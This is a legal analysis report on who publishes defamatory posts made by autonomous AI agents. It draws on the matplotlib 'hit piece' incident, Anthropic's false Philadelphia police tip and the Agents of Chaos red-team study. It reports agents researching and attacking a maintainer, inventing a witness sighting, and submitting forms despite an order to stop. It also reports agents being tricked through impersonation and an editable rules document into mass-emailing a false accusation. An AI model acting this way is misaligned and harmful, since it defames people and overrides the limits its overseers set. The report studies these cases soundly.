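# Who causes publication when an autonomous AI agent posts content on its own

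## What does it mean for an agent to publish on its own?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools and accounts. A chatbot's user decides what to do with the text it produces, but an agent can use its text to answer an email, comment on a website or add a page to a blog. Some people let their agents do this without reading what goes out. In February 2026, an agent with an anonymous owner published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, because he had turned down its code. A person harmed by such a post may have a claim in defamation, the branch of law that protects reputation, but it is much less clear whom they should sue.

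*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the change as a lengthening of the causal chain. When someone asks a model to draft an email, the chain has three links: the person types a request, the model produces a draft, and the person decides whether to send it. When someone tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and buy the ticket without further input from that person.

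### How an agent comes to post

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs software that runs it in a loop and carries out the commands in its output. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, is a fairly typical example. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the program receives a message and assembles the context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier conversation that the model will receive. The model then produces its output, and the program executes any tool calls in it and saves the results. A tool call is text in a fixed format that the program treats as a command, such as to open a page or post some text. The program returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. By default, a single run can last 48 hours before the program cuts it off.

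The agent needs an account to post anywhere. Whoever sets up the agent stores a credential in its settings, usually a token, which is a string of characters that a website accepts in place of a password. For example, OpenClaw's sample configuration for the messaging service Telegram has a line for a token. After that, the website receives each of the agent's posts as a valid request from the account, whether or not a person has seen it.

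OpenClaw can also run the model when nobody is at the keyboard. It does this on a timer, called a heartbeat, which is set by default to every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic log-in. The program puts a prewritten prompt where the user's message would normally go, and the default prompt instructs the model to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. The model's reply goes to no one unless the settings name a recipient. The model can still use its tools as in any other turn, so it may publish a post in response to a "user message" that no user typed.

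The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software uses files to carry information over. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, a file of default working rules, sets up daily notes and a long-term memory file that the agent reads and updates. A separate persona file describes the agent's character and conduct. Its starting text, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, invites the agent to revise the file and asks it to tell the user when it does. After some weeks, the instructions behind a post may therefore include both sentences that a person wrote and sentences that the agent added.

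OpenClaw's default rules put emails, tweets and public posts under the heading "Ask first", and its persona template contains the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Another version of the template calls for care with "anything public". But the default rules also list "commit and push your own changes" among the things an agent may do without asking. To push is to upload files to a shared code repository, and if that repository feeds a public website, pushing the files publishes them. Written instructions also only make some of the model's outputs more likely than others; they can't block an action. OpenClaw also offers hooks, small add-on programs that run before a tool call or an outgoing message and can block it. A deployer can install a hook, rely on the text alone or leave the text out. The persona file in the matplotlib case, as the agent's owner later released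 it, has no line about asking before public posts.

### Who stands behind the agent

The developer trains the underlying model, and so influences what it will write for anyone. The software maker writes the loop, the tools and the default files, and decides whether requests for approval are on by default, off by default or not available. The deployer starts a particular agent and gives it accounts and permissions. The user gives it tasks. The host is the website or service where the post appears. It has no part in writing the post, but it can remove the post and close the account.

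One party can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies the model, the software and the virtual computer for its ChatGPT Agent. The owner of the matplotlib agent was both deployer and user ("operator" for short), while others supplied the model and the software. In an office, the roles can be split among more parties. For example, a firm might buy an agent-building product that uses another company's model, and an employee who configured none of it might type in the tasks.

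Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Control over the agents is more dispersed. They write that when businesses build their own agents on a platform, the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, and they conclude that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". That seems right as a description of current practice, but it doesn't mean that nobody had control. Each party in the chain had some means of preventing a given post, and the law already covers harms with several contributors.

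Even listing the parties can be awkward. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the matplotlib case. The entry lists OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the alleged developers, and the model as an "unknown large language model". It lists both an unknown person and the agent itself as deployers.

### How much a person had to do with the post

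Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. A common scale for AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by what the user still does: directing every action, sharing the work, advising, approving certain steps, or only watching with an off-switch available. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before each step. This matters for liability because it means a person usually chose or accepted the lack of a human check on a post.

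Their scale grades agents, however, and a lawsuit is about one post. The same product can sit at several levels; ChatGPT Agent runs from plain question-answering to acting on websites, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not foresee which requests will set off real actions. For publication it is more useful to ask what a person did about the post in question. In descending order of involvement:

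1. The person dictates the post. A café owner gives the agent two sentences and has it put them online word for word.
2. The person approves a draft. The agent drafts a reply to a bad review, and the owner reads it and clicks "send".
3. The person orders a post on a subject. The owner asks for a post about last night's council meeting and never looks at the result.
4. The person gives a standing instruction to post. The matplotlib agent's operator, in the account that AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces, told it to blog frequently about its work, and did not review the post about Shambaugh.
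5. The person gives a goal, and posting is only a means to it. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept it wrote to people connected with the event and agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs.
6. The person forbids such a post. A dentist writes into the persona file that the agent must never discuss patients in public, and the agent answers a patient's complaint by accusing her of not paying her bills.

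In this report, an agent publishes on its own in the last three situations: when it posts under a standing instruction, in pursuit of a goal, or against a ban. In the others, a person chose the words, saw them, or at least ordered that particular post, so the software makes less difference to who caused publication.

The steps are less distinct in practice than in a numbered list. Approval can be meaningless, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who rubber-stamp whatever the agent shows them. One incident can also involve two steps. The matplotlib operator had asked for blog posts but, by the operator's own account, not for an attack, so the instruction covers posting but arguably not the content. Yao classifies the harmful step rather than the whole incident, which seems the better method, though it requires a record of the steps.

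### What a defamation claim requires

In the United States the person suing, the plaintiff, has to establish roughly four things.

- A false statement of fact: the post asserts something untrue about the plaintiff that damages reputation, as opposed to an insult or an opinion.
- Publication: the statement reaches at least one person other than the plaintiff, in the formulation of New Jersey Courts' *Charge 3.11B*, a model instruction for juries.
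- Fault: for a private individual, negligence is generally enough, while a public figure must show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, as the Digital Media Law Project explains.
- Harm: lost work, expenses, humiliation or distress, although the law presumes harm for some kinds of accusation.

Publication and fault are the elements of defamation that are hardest to apply to an agent's unprompted post. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes publication as an intentional act by the defendant. Fault depends on what the defendant knew or should have checked. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson write that the defamation framework presumes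 an identifiable human speaker. With an AI system, they say, courts must decide whether to treat its owner, developer or deployer as the publisher.

Besides defaming someone, a post can disclose private facts, harass someone, or give the police a false report. Plaintiffs often bring several claims together, and the outcomes can differ. In *William Armstrong v. Karen Thompson*, a District of Columbia case, the plaintiff brought five claims over a letter that warned a prospective employer against him. The appeal court upheld judgment against him on defamation, two kinds of invasion of privacy and infliction of emotional distress, but revived his claim for interference with a contract. Defamation is still the best test for agents. Publication is one of its elements, so a court must decide whose act the publication was in order to decide the case. Defamation also requires proof of fault, even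 though no person may have known what the post contained.

### Cause, publisher and payer

Lawyers use "cause" in two senses. Suppose a driver parks on a hill, forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into a neighbour's fence. The lapse is a but-for cause of the damage because the fence would still be standing without it. It is also a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability, because handbrakes are meant to stop parked cars from rolling. Now suppose the neighbour goes out to buy materials for repairs and is struck by lightning. He would have been at home if the driver had set the handbrake, so the lapse is a but-for cause of his injury, but it is not a proximate cause and the driver is not liable. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained that proximate cause excludes links so thin that the result is closer to "mere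 fortuity" (quoted by NCVLI, a crime victims' law institute, 2014).

The but-for test excludes almost nobody when an agent posts. Without the model, the software, the account, the operator's first instruction or the host's server, there would in most cases be no post. The model is a partial exception, because the matplotlib operator switched between several models and a different one might have produced much the same text. Most of the argument is therefore about proximate cause.

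Who caused a post and who published it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (Stanford HAI, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker, logs on to Twitter in the owner's name and posts vicious lies about the coworker. The causes of the post include the owner's complaint, the agent's permission to tweet and the manufacturer's design. Who published it depends on the law's tests for a publisher, which may give a different answer. Twitter's servers, for example, were also a but-for cause, since the post could not have appeared without them, but that alone may not make Twitter the publisher.

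Who should pay is a separate question. Under vicarious liability, an employer who was not at fault may have to pay for a libel that an employee wrote and the employer never saw. The Stanford group also suggested that the law might require people to buy insurance before they let an agent speak in public, in which case an insurer would pay without having caused or published anything. A legislature can settle one of these questions without settling the others. California's AB 316 bars those who develop, modify or use an AI system from using its autonomous operation as a defence in itself but, as Yao points out, does not specify how the user and the developer should divide the damages.

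## What have agents published without being told to?

The fullest record of an agent publishing on its own comes from Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer the agent wrote about. He described the incident in four blog posts in February 2026 as new facts emerged, and the AI Incident Database has a copy of the third, which analyses the agent's activity. Other cases are less fully documented, and they vary considerably in how closely a person was involved in producing the message.

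### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers, like those of many free software projects, had been receiving a lot of poor code that people produced with AI tools. They responded by requiring that a human take part in every contribution and be able to show that they understand it. In the second week of February, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the submission, a decision he describes as routine.

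The agent then reviewed Shambaugh's contribution history, looked for personal information about him elsewhere online, and wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It published the post on its own blog on 11 February and linked to it in a comment on the matplotlib request, where other developers would see it. In a second post, "Two Hours of War", it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later published an apology, but the first post stayed up.

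The agent did all this through the command-line tool of GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The tool lets a program submit code, comment on discussions and update files with typed commands. The agent's blog was also a set of files on GitHub, so the agent could publish an essay from the same account it used to offer code to matplotlib, without further permission.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's movements from GitHub's activity data, using a method that Robert Lehmann had sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within that period, with the attack coming 8 hours in. A person couldn't have kept up that pace, so the pattern is good evidence that software was doing the routine work. It is weaker evidence that the agent posted the attack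 without direction, because a person could have sent it a single message in the eighth hour. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%.

Despite the post's tone, it is unclear how much of it could support a defamation claim. A court could check some of its statements. The agent wrote that Shambaugh had closed its request, which was true, and that he had hidden comments from other bots. It also wrote that nothing was wrong with the code and that he had rejected it because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This last claim distorts the project's rule, which asked for a responsible human and did not ban code written with AI, although the difference is small for an agent operating without a human.

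Much of the rest is opinion or abuse. The agent portrayed Shambaugh as a gatekeeper who acted out of prejudice and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". Its claims about his motives are harder to classify. It wrote that its code had "threatened him" and made up an anxious thought for him about his value as a programmer. Whether he felt threatened is in principle a matter of fact, but the agent introduced the passage with "Here's what I think actually happened", and most readers would take it as a guess. Shambaugh adds that the post presented hallucinated details, meaning ones the model had made up, as truth. A defamation lawyer would start with those details, because evidence can show that a detail is false but can't do much to disprove a word like "fiefdom".

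Another false text about Shambaugh soon followed. A senior reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story, and the published article contained quotations that Shambaugh had never uttered. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. As Shambaugh observes, they knew whom to be unhappy with, whereas for the blog post they had only a bot's name.

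### What the operator had set up

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement included in Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), the last of his four posts, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's own files. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full view of what the agent was doing.

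The operator wanted little to do with the daily work. They told the agent to create scheduled tasks and manage them on its own, such as checking for mentions of its name, finding new projects, submitting code and answering comments. They also told it to build a website and "blog frequently" about its work, because they preferred reading a blog to receiving messages. The agent's progress reports therefore went directly onto the public web, where strangers could read them before the operator did.

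By this account, the agent did sometimes check in. When it told the operator about a comment on one of its code requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Other messages were about as short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". The instruction not to ask is probably the most important fact in the statement, because it suggests the operator didn't simply overlook the lack of a check on the agent's posts.

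The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denies reviewing the post, but between those denials also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A plaintiff's lawyer would ask about that line, though it is probably a slip for "did not", given the denials on either side.

The operator also released the persona file. The line "Your a scientific programming God!" appears near the top, and later instructions are to have strong opinions, call things out, and support free speech and the First Amendment. The lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" apply directly to a quarrel with a maintainer. The file has one short rule about restraint: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no instructions to be malicious and no jailbreak,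 a text designed to defeat a model's safety training.

As in OpenClaw's template, the agent is invited to revise the file and asked to tell the user about any change. Even so, the operator does not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or last changed. The agent spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up material there. Shambaugh thinks the spelling mistakes suggest a human writer, but that many of the other lines read like a model's prose. If the agent added "Don't stand down" itself, part of the instruction behind the attack was its own earlier output, and the operator's contribution was to leave the file editable and not check it.

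The operator's conduct after the post is easier to establish. When the agent reported that its blog link had drawn a hostile reaction, the operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences. It later commented on GitHub that, after the matplotlib incident, it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens on arguments. Shambaugh gives the comment little weight because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. The operator has not explained why the agent kept running for those six days. It stopped being active on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

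### The murder tip

In the Philadelphia case, the false message went to the police, and no anonymous owner was involved. The primary source is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a 9 October report on unintended actions by the company's Claude models in tests and daily work.

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police collect tips about open homicide cases, and filled in the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the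 page contained no description of a perpetrator. It ended by asking the police to get in touch, but left the fields for a name and contact details empty.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere, open an account, make purchases, enter personal data or make any "destructive" submission during the test. But as the company concedes, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". That gap looks foreseeable in a test on random web pages, since a great many of them have forms. It also shows that a list of banned acts covers only what its writer thought of. Most people would call deleting somebody's files "destructive", but few would think to apply the word to an invented sighting near a murder scene.

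Anthropic says, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company's view may change with further analysis. The tip's vagueness makes this plausible, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) rightly notes that the form received a first-person sighting with nothing to mark it as a sample. Anthropic gives a more general explanation in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The tip does not fit that description very well, since no restriction prevented Claude from submitting the form.

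Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks, until Anthropic found it on 28 September, shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. The police department says Anthropic told it about the tip on 7 October and met with it the next day, though a note in Anthropic's report says it notified the police on 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip had ended up as spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting. The department was glad of its safeguards but said they "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as a witness. Novaknown counts 81 days when the police did not know about the tip, and Anthropic knew about it for the last nine.

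The case is a limited test of defamation law. The tip named no suspect, so it damaged no particular person's reputation. The police also say that nobody had reviewed it, so its first reader at the department was apparently an officer who went looking for it in October. The case is still useful because it is clear who was behind the agent. Anthropic trained the model, arranged the test, wrote the instructions and set the task, and the only other party was the police department that hosted the form. The remaining difficulty is that Anthropic ran a process that sent a false statement which nobody at the company had chosen, read or wanted.

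Another incident in Anthropic's report is closer to publication than those that involve hacking or getting around a fee. Anthropic had told Claude to fill in forms on a government website and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted them anyway. According to Novaknown, Anthropic says the model expected another confirmation page. The same article cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a State Department form. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

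Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when the company tested them. No such safeguard was in place during the July test to prevent access to the police form.

### Damaging messages in a laboratory

Incidents outside the laboratory become known only if someone notices them, and the best evidence often stays on a private computer. Researchers can keep better records in a laboratory. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. The agents had email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run any command and edit any of their own files, including their operating instructions.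 Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The team describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and several in which an attack failed. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, since one case is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

The case closest to defamation happened after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it that someone named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. (The name is Hebrew for Haman the Wicked, the villain of the Book of Esther.) She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash sent the email to its full mailing list and beyond, and within minutes people were asking her what it was about. Ash would also have posted on Moltbook, but its account was temporarily suspended.

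The impersonation was simple. Anyone on Discord can change their display name, but their numerical user ID stays the same. When an impostor tried this earlier in a channel where Ash already had the conversation, the agent compared the IDs and refused. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the exchange, and Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. So the agent could make the right check, but whether it did depended on what was in its context.

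A person wrote the accusation and told Ash to distribute it, so the agent did not invent a libel. Ash accepted the stranger's authority and claims, and immediately sent the accusation to everyone it could reach. A gullible new employee might also have believed the stranger, but probably wouldn't have messaged every contact within minutes.

In a different experiment, another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the Discord server, stored in an online file the researcher could edit later. He then added a table of banned members with alleged offences such as violence and privacy violations. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed those members from the server. Ash also sent other agents the link to the constitution without being prompted. An agent that treats an outside document as its rules can therefore spread whatever someone writes in it, and the agent's owner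 may not know the text has changed.

The study also describes a post that Ash's real owner ordered. A researcher had given Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own mail set-up instead, which left the email untouched on the provider's server. The next day, the owner told Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, which included the remark "Nuclear options work" and drew further attention to the secret's existence.

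A day after that post, the team learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having deleted the password "without authorization, which constitutes credential theft". The charge was false, because the researcher had asked for the deletion and approved it twice. It did no legal harm, since the law doesn't protect an agent's reputation, but the same words about Ash's owner would have accused a real person of a crime. Nobody has reported whether a human was involved in making the list, which has since disappeared.

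Shapira and colleagues found that people initiated most of the actions in their study, which counts against the more dramatic accounts of autonomous agents. OpenClaw's timers often failed to fire, and even after repairs the agents hardly ever used them to pursue a goal over time unless someone had told them exactly how. They tended to ask for instructions, even when their owner had told them to act autonomously. MJ Rathbun behaved differently. According to its operator's statement, it had explicit orders to build its own schedule and not to ask, which suggests that a person had configured much of its independence.

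Similar doubts apply to Moltbook as a whole. The site registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, which would make it by far the largest collection of posts that no person ordered. However, Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there. It is unclear whether these people typed the posts themselves or only prompted their agents to write them.

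### Grok, and a Dutch bot of 2015

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a string of antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised four days later. It blamed a change to code "upstream" of the bot, not the underlying language model. According to xAI, outdated instructions had made Grok model its replies on X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Among other things, the instructions told Grok to answer like a human, reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

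xAI had trained the model, written the instructions and opened the account, and since March 2025 it had owned X as well. Developer, software maker, deployer and host were thus one company, and its explanation moved the blame from one part of that company to another. For a plaintiff this would hardly matter. But if one firm had supplied the model and a second had written the instructions, the same explanation would be a defence for the first and an accusation against the second. The matplotlib operator, who used several companies' models under a persona file of uncertain authorship, is in roughly that position.

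In February 2015, long before language models of this kind existed, Dutch police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a programmer in Amsterdam, about a Twitter bot that assembled sentences at random from his old tweets. One of its sentences was a threat to kill people, apparently in connection with an event in the city. He took the bot down at the police's request. Afterwards he wrote that he was apparently responsible for its output because it ran under his name and used his words.

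Van der Goot started a program, gave it an account and let it post without checking its posts. The person whose agent researched its target and wrote a structured attack did much the same. Van der Goot's bot had no goal, memory or persona file, and its output was a matter of chance, so nobody could seriously have argued that it chose to make a threat. That argument is more tempting for an agent that researches its target and plans an attack.

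### Where the cases fall on the scale

The six steps of human involvement run from a person dictating a post (step 1) to a person forbidding it (step 6). Based on the facts above, the cases fall roughly at these steps.

| Case | What a person had asked for | Step |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Frequent blog posts about its work, and replies without asking first | 4: standing instruction |
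| The Philadelphia tip | Example tasks on random web pages | 5: goal |
| Claude's government forms | Completed forms, with an order to stop before submitting | 6: ban |
| Ash's Moltbook post about the secret | A post summing up the previous day | 3: order for a post |
| Ash's email about "Haman Harasha" | From the impostor, a warning to all contacts; from the owner, nothing | 3 for the impostor |
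| Grok's replies of July 2025 | From xAI, replies to users in general; from the user, a reply to one post | 4 for xAI, 3 for the user |
| The Dutch bot | Random tweets | 4: standing instruction |

How to classify the matplotlib post depends on whether one believes the operator. If the operator saw the draft and let it through, the post belongs at step 2 and is an ordinary libel case, except that an AI agent drafted the text. Placing it at step 6 seems a stretch. That would mean reading "Don't be an asshole" as a prohibition on attacking a volunteer, but the rule is too vague to single out any particular post, and the same file also included an instruction not to back down.

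It is unclear whether Anthropic's general ban on "anything destructive" covered the Philadelphia tip. Someone who reads the ban broadly could move the tip to step 6. On the narrower reading, which is also Anthropic's, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and the agent submitted the tip to complete its task.

Ash's email fits the scale least well, because the scale assumes that whoever gives the orders has a right to give them. The owner had given the agent an email account and a list of contacts, but no reliable way to tell him apart from someone using his name. He had not asked for a post, set a goal that called for one, or forbidden one.

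## Is a person the publisher of a post they never saw?

American courts often take their definition of publication from section 577 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a non-binding summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. The law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the section in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Existing Duty Not to Continue Displaying Posts on Physical Property*. Under subsection 1, publication means communicating defamatory matter, "intentionally or by a negligent act", to someone other than the person it defames. Under subsection 2, a person who knows that defamatory matter is displayed on land or chattels (movable property) under their control, and who "intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove" it, is liable for its continued publication.

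Someone might publish an agent's post without having seen it beforehand, either by communicating it through setting the agent to work or by finding out about it later and leaving it up.

### A standing order to blog

The matplotlib operator gave an agent a blog and told it to post often. The Restatement's commentary treats a communication as intentional if the person acts in order to convey the matter to someone else, or knows that the act is substantially certain to do so. The operator certainly wanted text to reach the public, but they can't have acted in order to convey any particular sentence about Scott Shambaugh, since no such sentence existed when they gave the order.

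Old law about printers helps the plaintiff. In *McLeod v St Aubyn*, an 1899 appeal, Lord Morris said that a printer who intends to publish "cannot plead as a justification that he did not know the contents". The defendant, who had only handed someone an unread copy of a newspaper, was not liable because he had never meant to publish anything. The operator is more like the printer, because they set up the blog so that writing would appear on it. But a printer can read the text before printing it, while the operator could have read the post before it went up only by making the agent wait for approval. Instead, they told the agent not to ask, at least for comments on code.

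If a court is unwilling to call this intentional, it can still consider whether it was negligent. Under the commentary, an act is a negligent communication if a reasonable person would recognize that it creates an unreasonable risk of conveying defamatory matter to a third party. For example, the writer of an accusing letter might leave it open on a shared desk. This carelessness about whether words will reach other people is separate from carelessness about whether they are true, which belongs to the element of fault.

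Unlike the letter's writer, who knows the words and is careless about who will read them, the owner of a blogging agent knows that people can read the posts and is careless about what they will contain. The relevant risk is therefore that a post the owner hasn't read will sooner or later defame someone. By February 2026 it was hard to call that risk remote, because language models had a long record of inventing facts about real people and OpenClaw's own default rules listed public posts under "Ask first". The operator could answer that the agent wrote about scientific software, a subject on which people seldom write libels, and that nothing in the persona file called for lies.

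The further a post strays from what a person ordered, the more the claim depends on negligence. Anthropic wanted example tasks from its model, not a message to the Philadelphia police, so it is implausible that it intentionally communicated the murder tip. It is much more plausible that sending a model to random web pages without a rule against submitting forms was negligent. In some cases there may be neither intention nor negligence. Suppose a dentist forbids an agent to discuss patients and installs a hook that blocks public replies, but the hook fails because of a defect the dentist could not have discovered, and the agent posts a reply about a patient. It would be difficult to say that the dentist communicated the reply in either of the Restatement's senses.

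The section dates from 1977, and its drafters were thinking of letters, conversations and newspapers. The American Law Institute is now revising the law of defamation for the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Courts in other countries have decided several cases in which a computer, or a large number of strangers, produced words the defendant had not seen.

### Carriers and search engines in England

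The usual starting point in England is the High Court's decision in *Bunt v Tilley* (2006). John Bunt sued three people over internet postings, along with AOL, Tiscali and BT, which had connected them to the internet but did not host the postings. Mr Justice Eady dismissed the claims against the companies after considering what each "did, or failed to do, in the chain of communication". He accepted that a publisher need not know that the words are defamatory, but he required "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words" and said that a "passive instrumental role" is not enough.

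The judge also described the minimum slightly differently, as a degree of awareness or at least "an assumption of general responsibility", such as the law has long recognised in editors. Much of the outcome for an agent's owner depends on which description a court prefers. A defendant who never saw the post will stress the phrase "the relevant words". But an editor is responsible even for pages they haven't read, and a person who starts a blog, chooses its subject and appoints its only writer has taken on quite similar responsibility.

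Three years later the same judge considered an automatic process in *Metropolitan International Schools Ltd v Designtechnica Corp*. A company that sold distance-learning courses sued over comments on a web forum and over Google search results that repeated some of the words. The judge held that Google had not "authorised or caused the snippet to appear" in any meaningful sense, because a program had produced it in response to a user's search. *Google not Liable for Defamatory Search Engine Results*, by the law firm Swan Turton, notes that he reached this result even though Google had received a complaint. On that point, IPwars' *Google and facilitating or authorising* (2009) quotes his reasoning that a search engine, unlike a website host who can take a page down, cannot "merely press a button" to stop words from reappearing, because it has no control over what people will search for.

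The remarks about automatic processes could give an operator some help. However, the words in Google's snippet came from people on a forum that Google did not run, and they appeared when a stranger typed a query. The matplotlib post had no outside author, and the operator could have had it deleted. English courts have not yet decided a case of this kind. In July 2026, Nataly Tedone wrote on the media law blog Inforrm that the identity of an AI statement's publisher is "one of the most difficult questions in this area".

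### Taking part in Australia and Canada

Australian law requires less for someone to count as a publisher. *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021) arose from news stories about Dylan Voller, whose treatment in a youth detention centre had become a national scandal. Several media companies posted the stories on their Facebook pages, where members of the public added comments that Voller said were defamatory. The companies argued that they could not be publishers of statements they neither knew about nor intended to communicate.

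The High Court of Australia rejected this argument by five votes to two. It relied on an older rule that anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating defamatory matter is a publisher, whatever they know about its content. The companies had encouraged and helped people to comment by setting up public pages and posting stories on them. This made them publishers, although the court left open whether they had a defence. Several states have since passed a statutory defence for people in this position, but the test for publication has not changed.

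The court reached the opposite result a year later in *Google v Defteros*. George Defteros, a Melbourne solicitor, sued because a search for his name produced a link to an old newspaper article about him. A majority held that Google had not taken part in communicating the article merely by helping people find it. The newspaper had written the article and put it on its own website without any encouragement from Google. Australian law therefore distinguishes between helping people find an existing text and creating a place for a text and inviting someone to write it. The operator of a blogging agent has done the second.

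The Canadian test is similar. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, consider an incident much like the matplotlib case. A person in Canada can be liable for having "aided, assisted, and advised" in a publication, and they think a court could apply this to someone who gives an agent its role and objectives or who fails to provide safeguards. They also observe that the more discretion an agent has, the harder it will be for the person in control to claim a merely passive role. An agent's independence may not protect its owner, because a person must usually do something active to create it, such as handing over an account or removing a request for approval.

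Treating the operator as a helper is difficult, though. The media companies Voller sued had helped human commenters, whom he could also have sued. An agent isn't a legal person, so it cannot commit a libel for its operator to assist. A court would have to treat the operator as a publisher in their own right, with the agent as the means of publishing.

### When software composes the words

The cases on autocomplete, the function that suggests how to finish a search, come closer to this because no one wrote the suggestion as a statement. In *Yeung v Google* (2014), the Hong Kong businessman Albert Yeung complained that Google's suggestions linked his name to triads, the Chinese criminal societies. Google said that the process was automatic and that it was only a passive intermediary. The judge thought there was a good arguable case that Google was a publisher, since it had designed a system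 to recombine what people typed into new suggestions, and the system was working as intended. She made no final finding because she was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had dealt with a similar complaint the year before, from a company whose founder's name brought up the search suggestions "Scientology" and "fraud". It held that Google was responsible for them in principle because its own program produced them, but had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. German courts are ordinarily more lenient still when a search engine lists other people's pages. They treat it as an indirect interferer, which contributes to someone else's infringement, rather than a direct one, which infringes somebody's rights by its own conduct. The search engine then has to act only when notified of an obvious violation.

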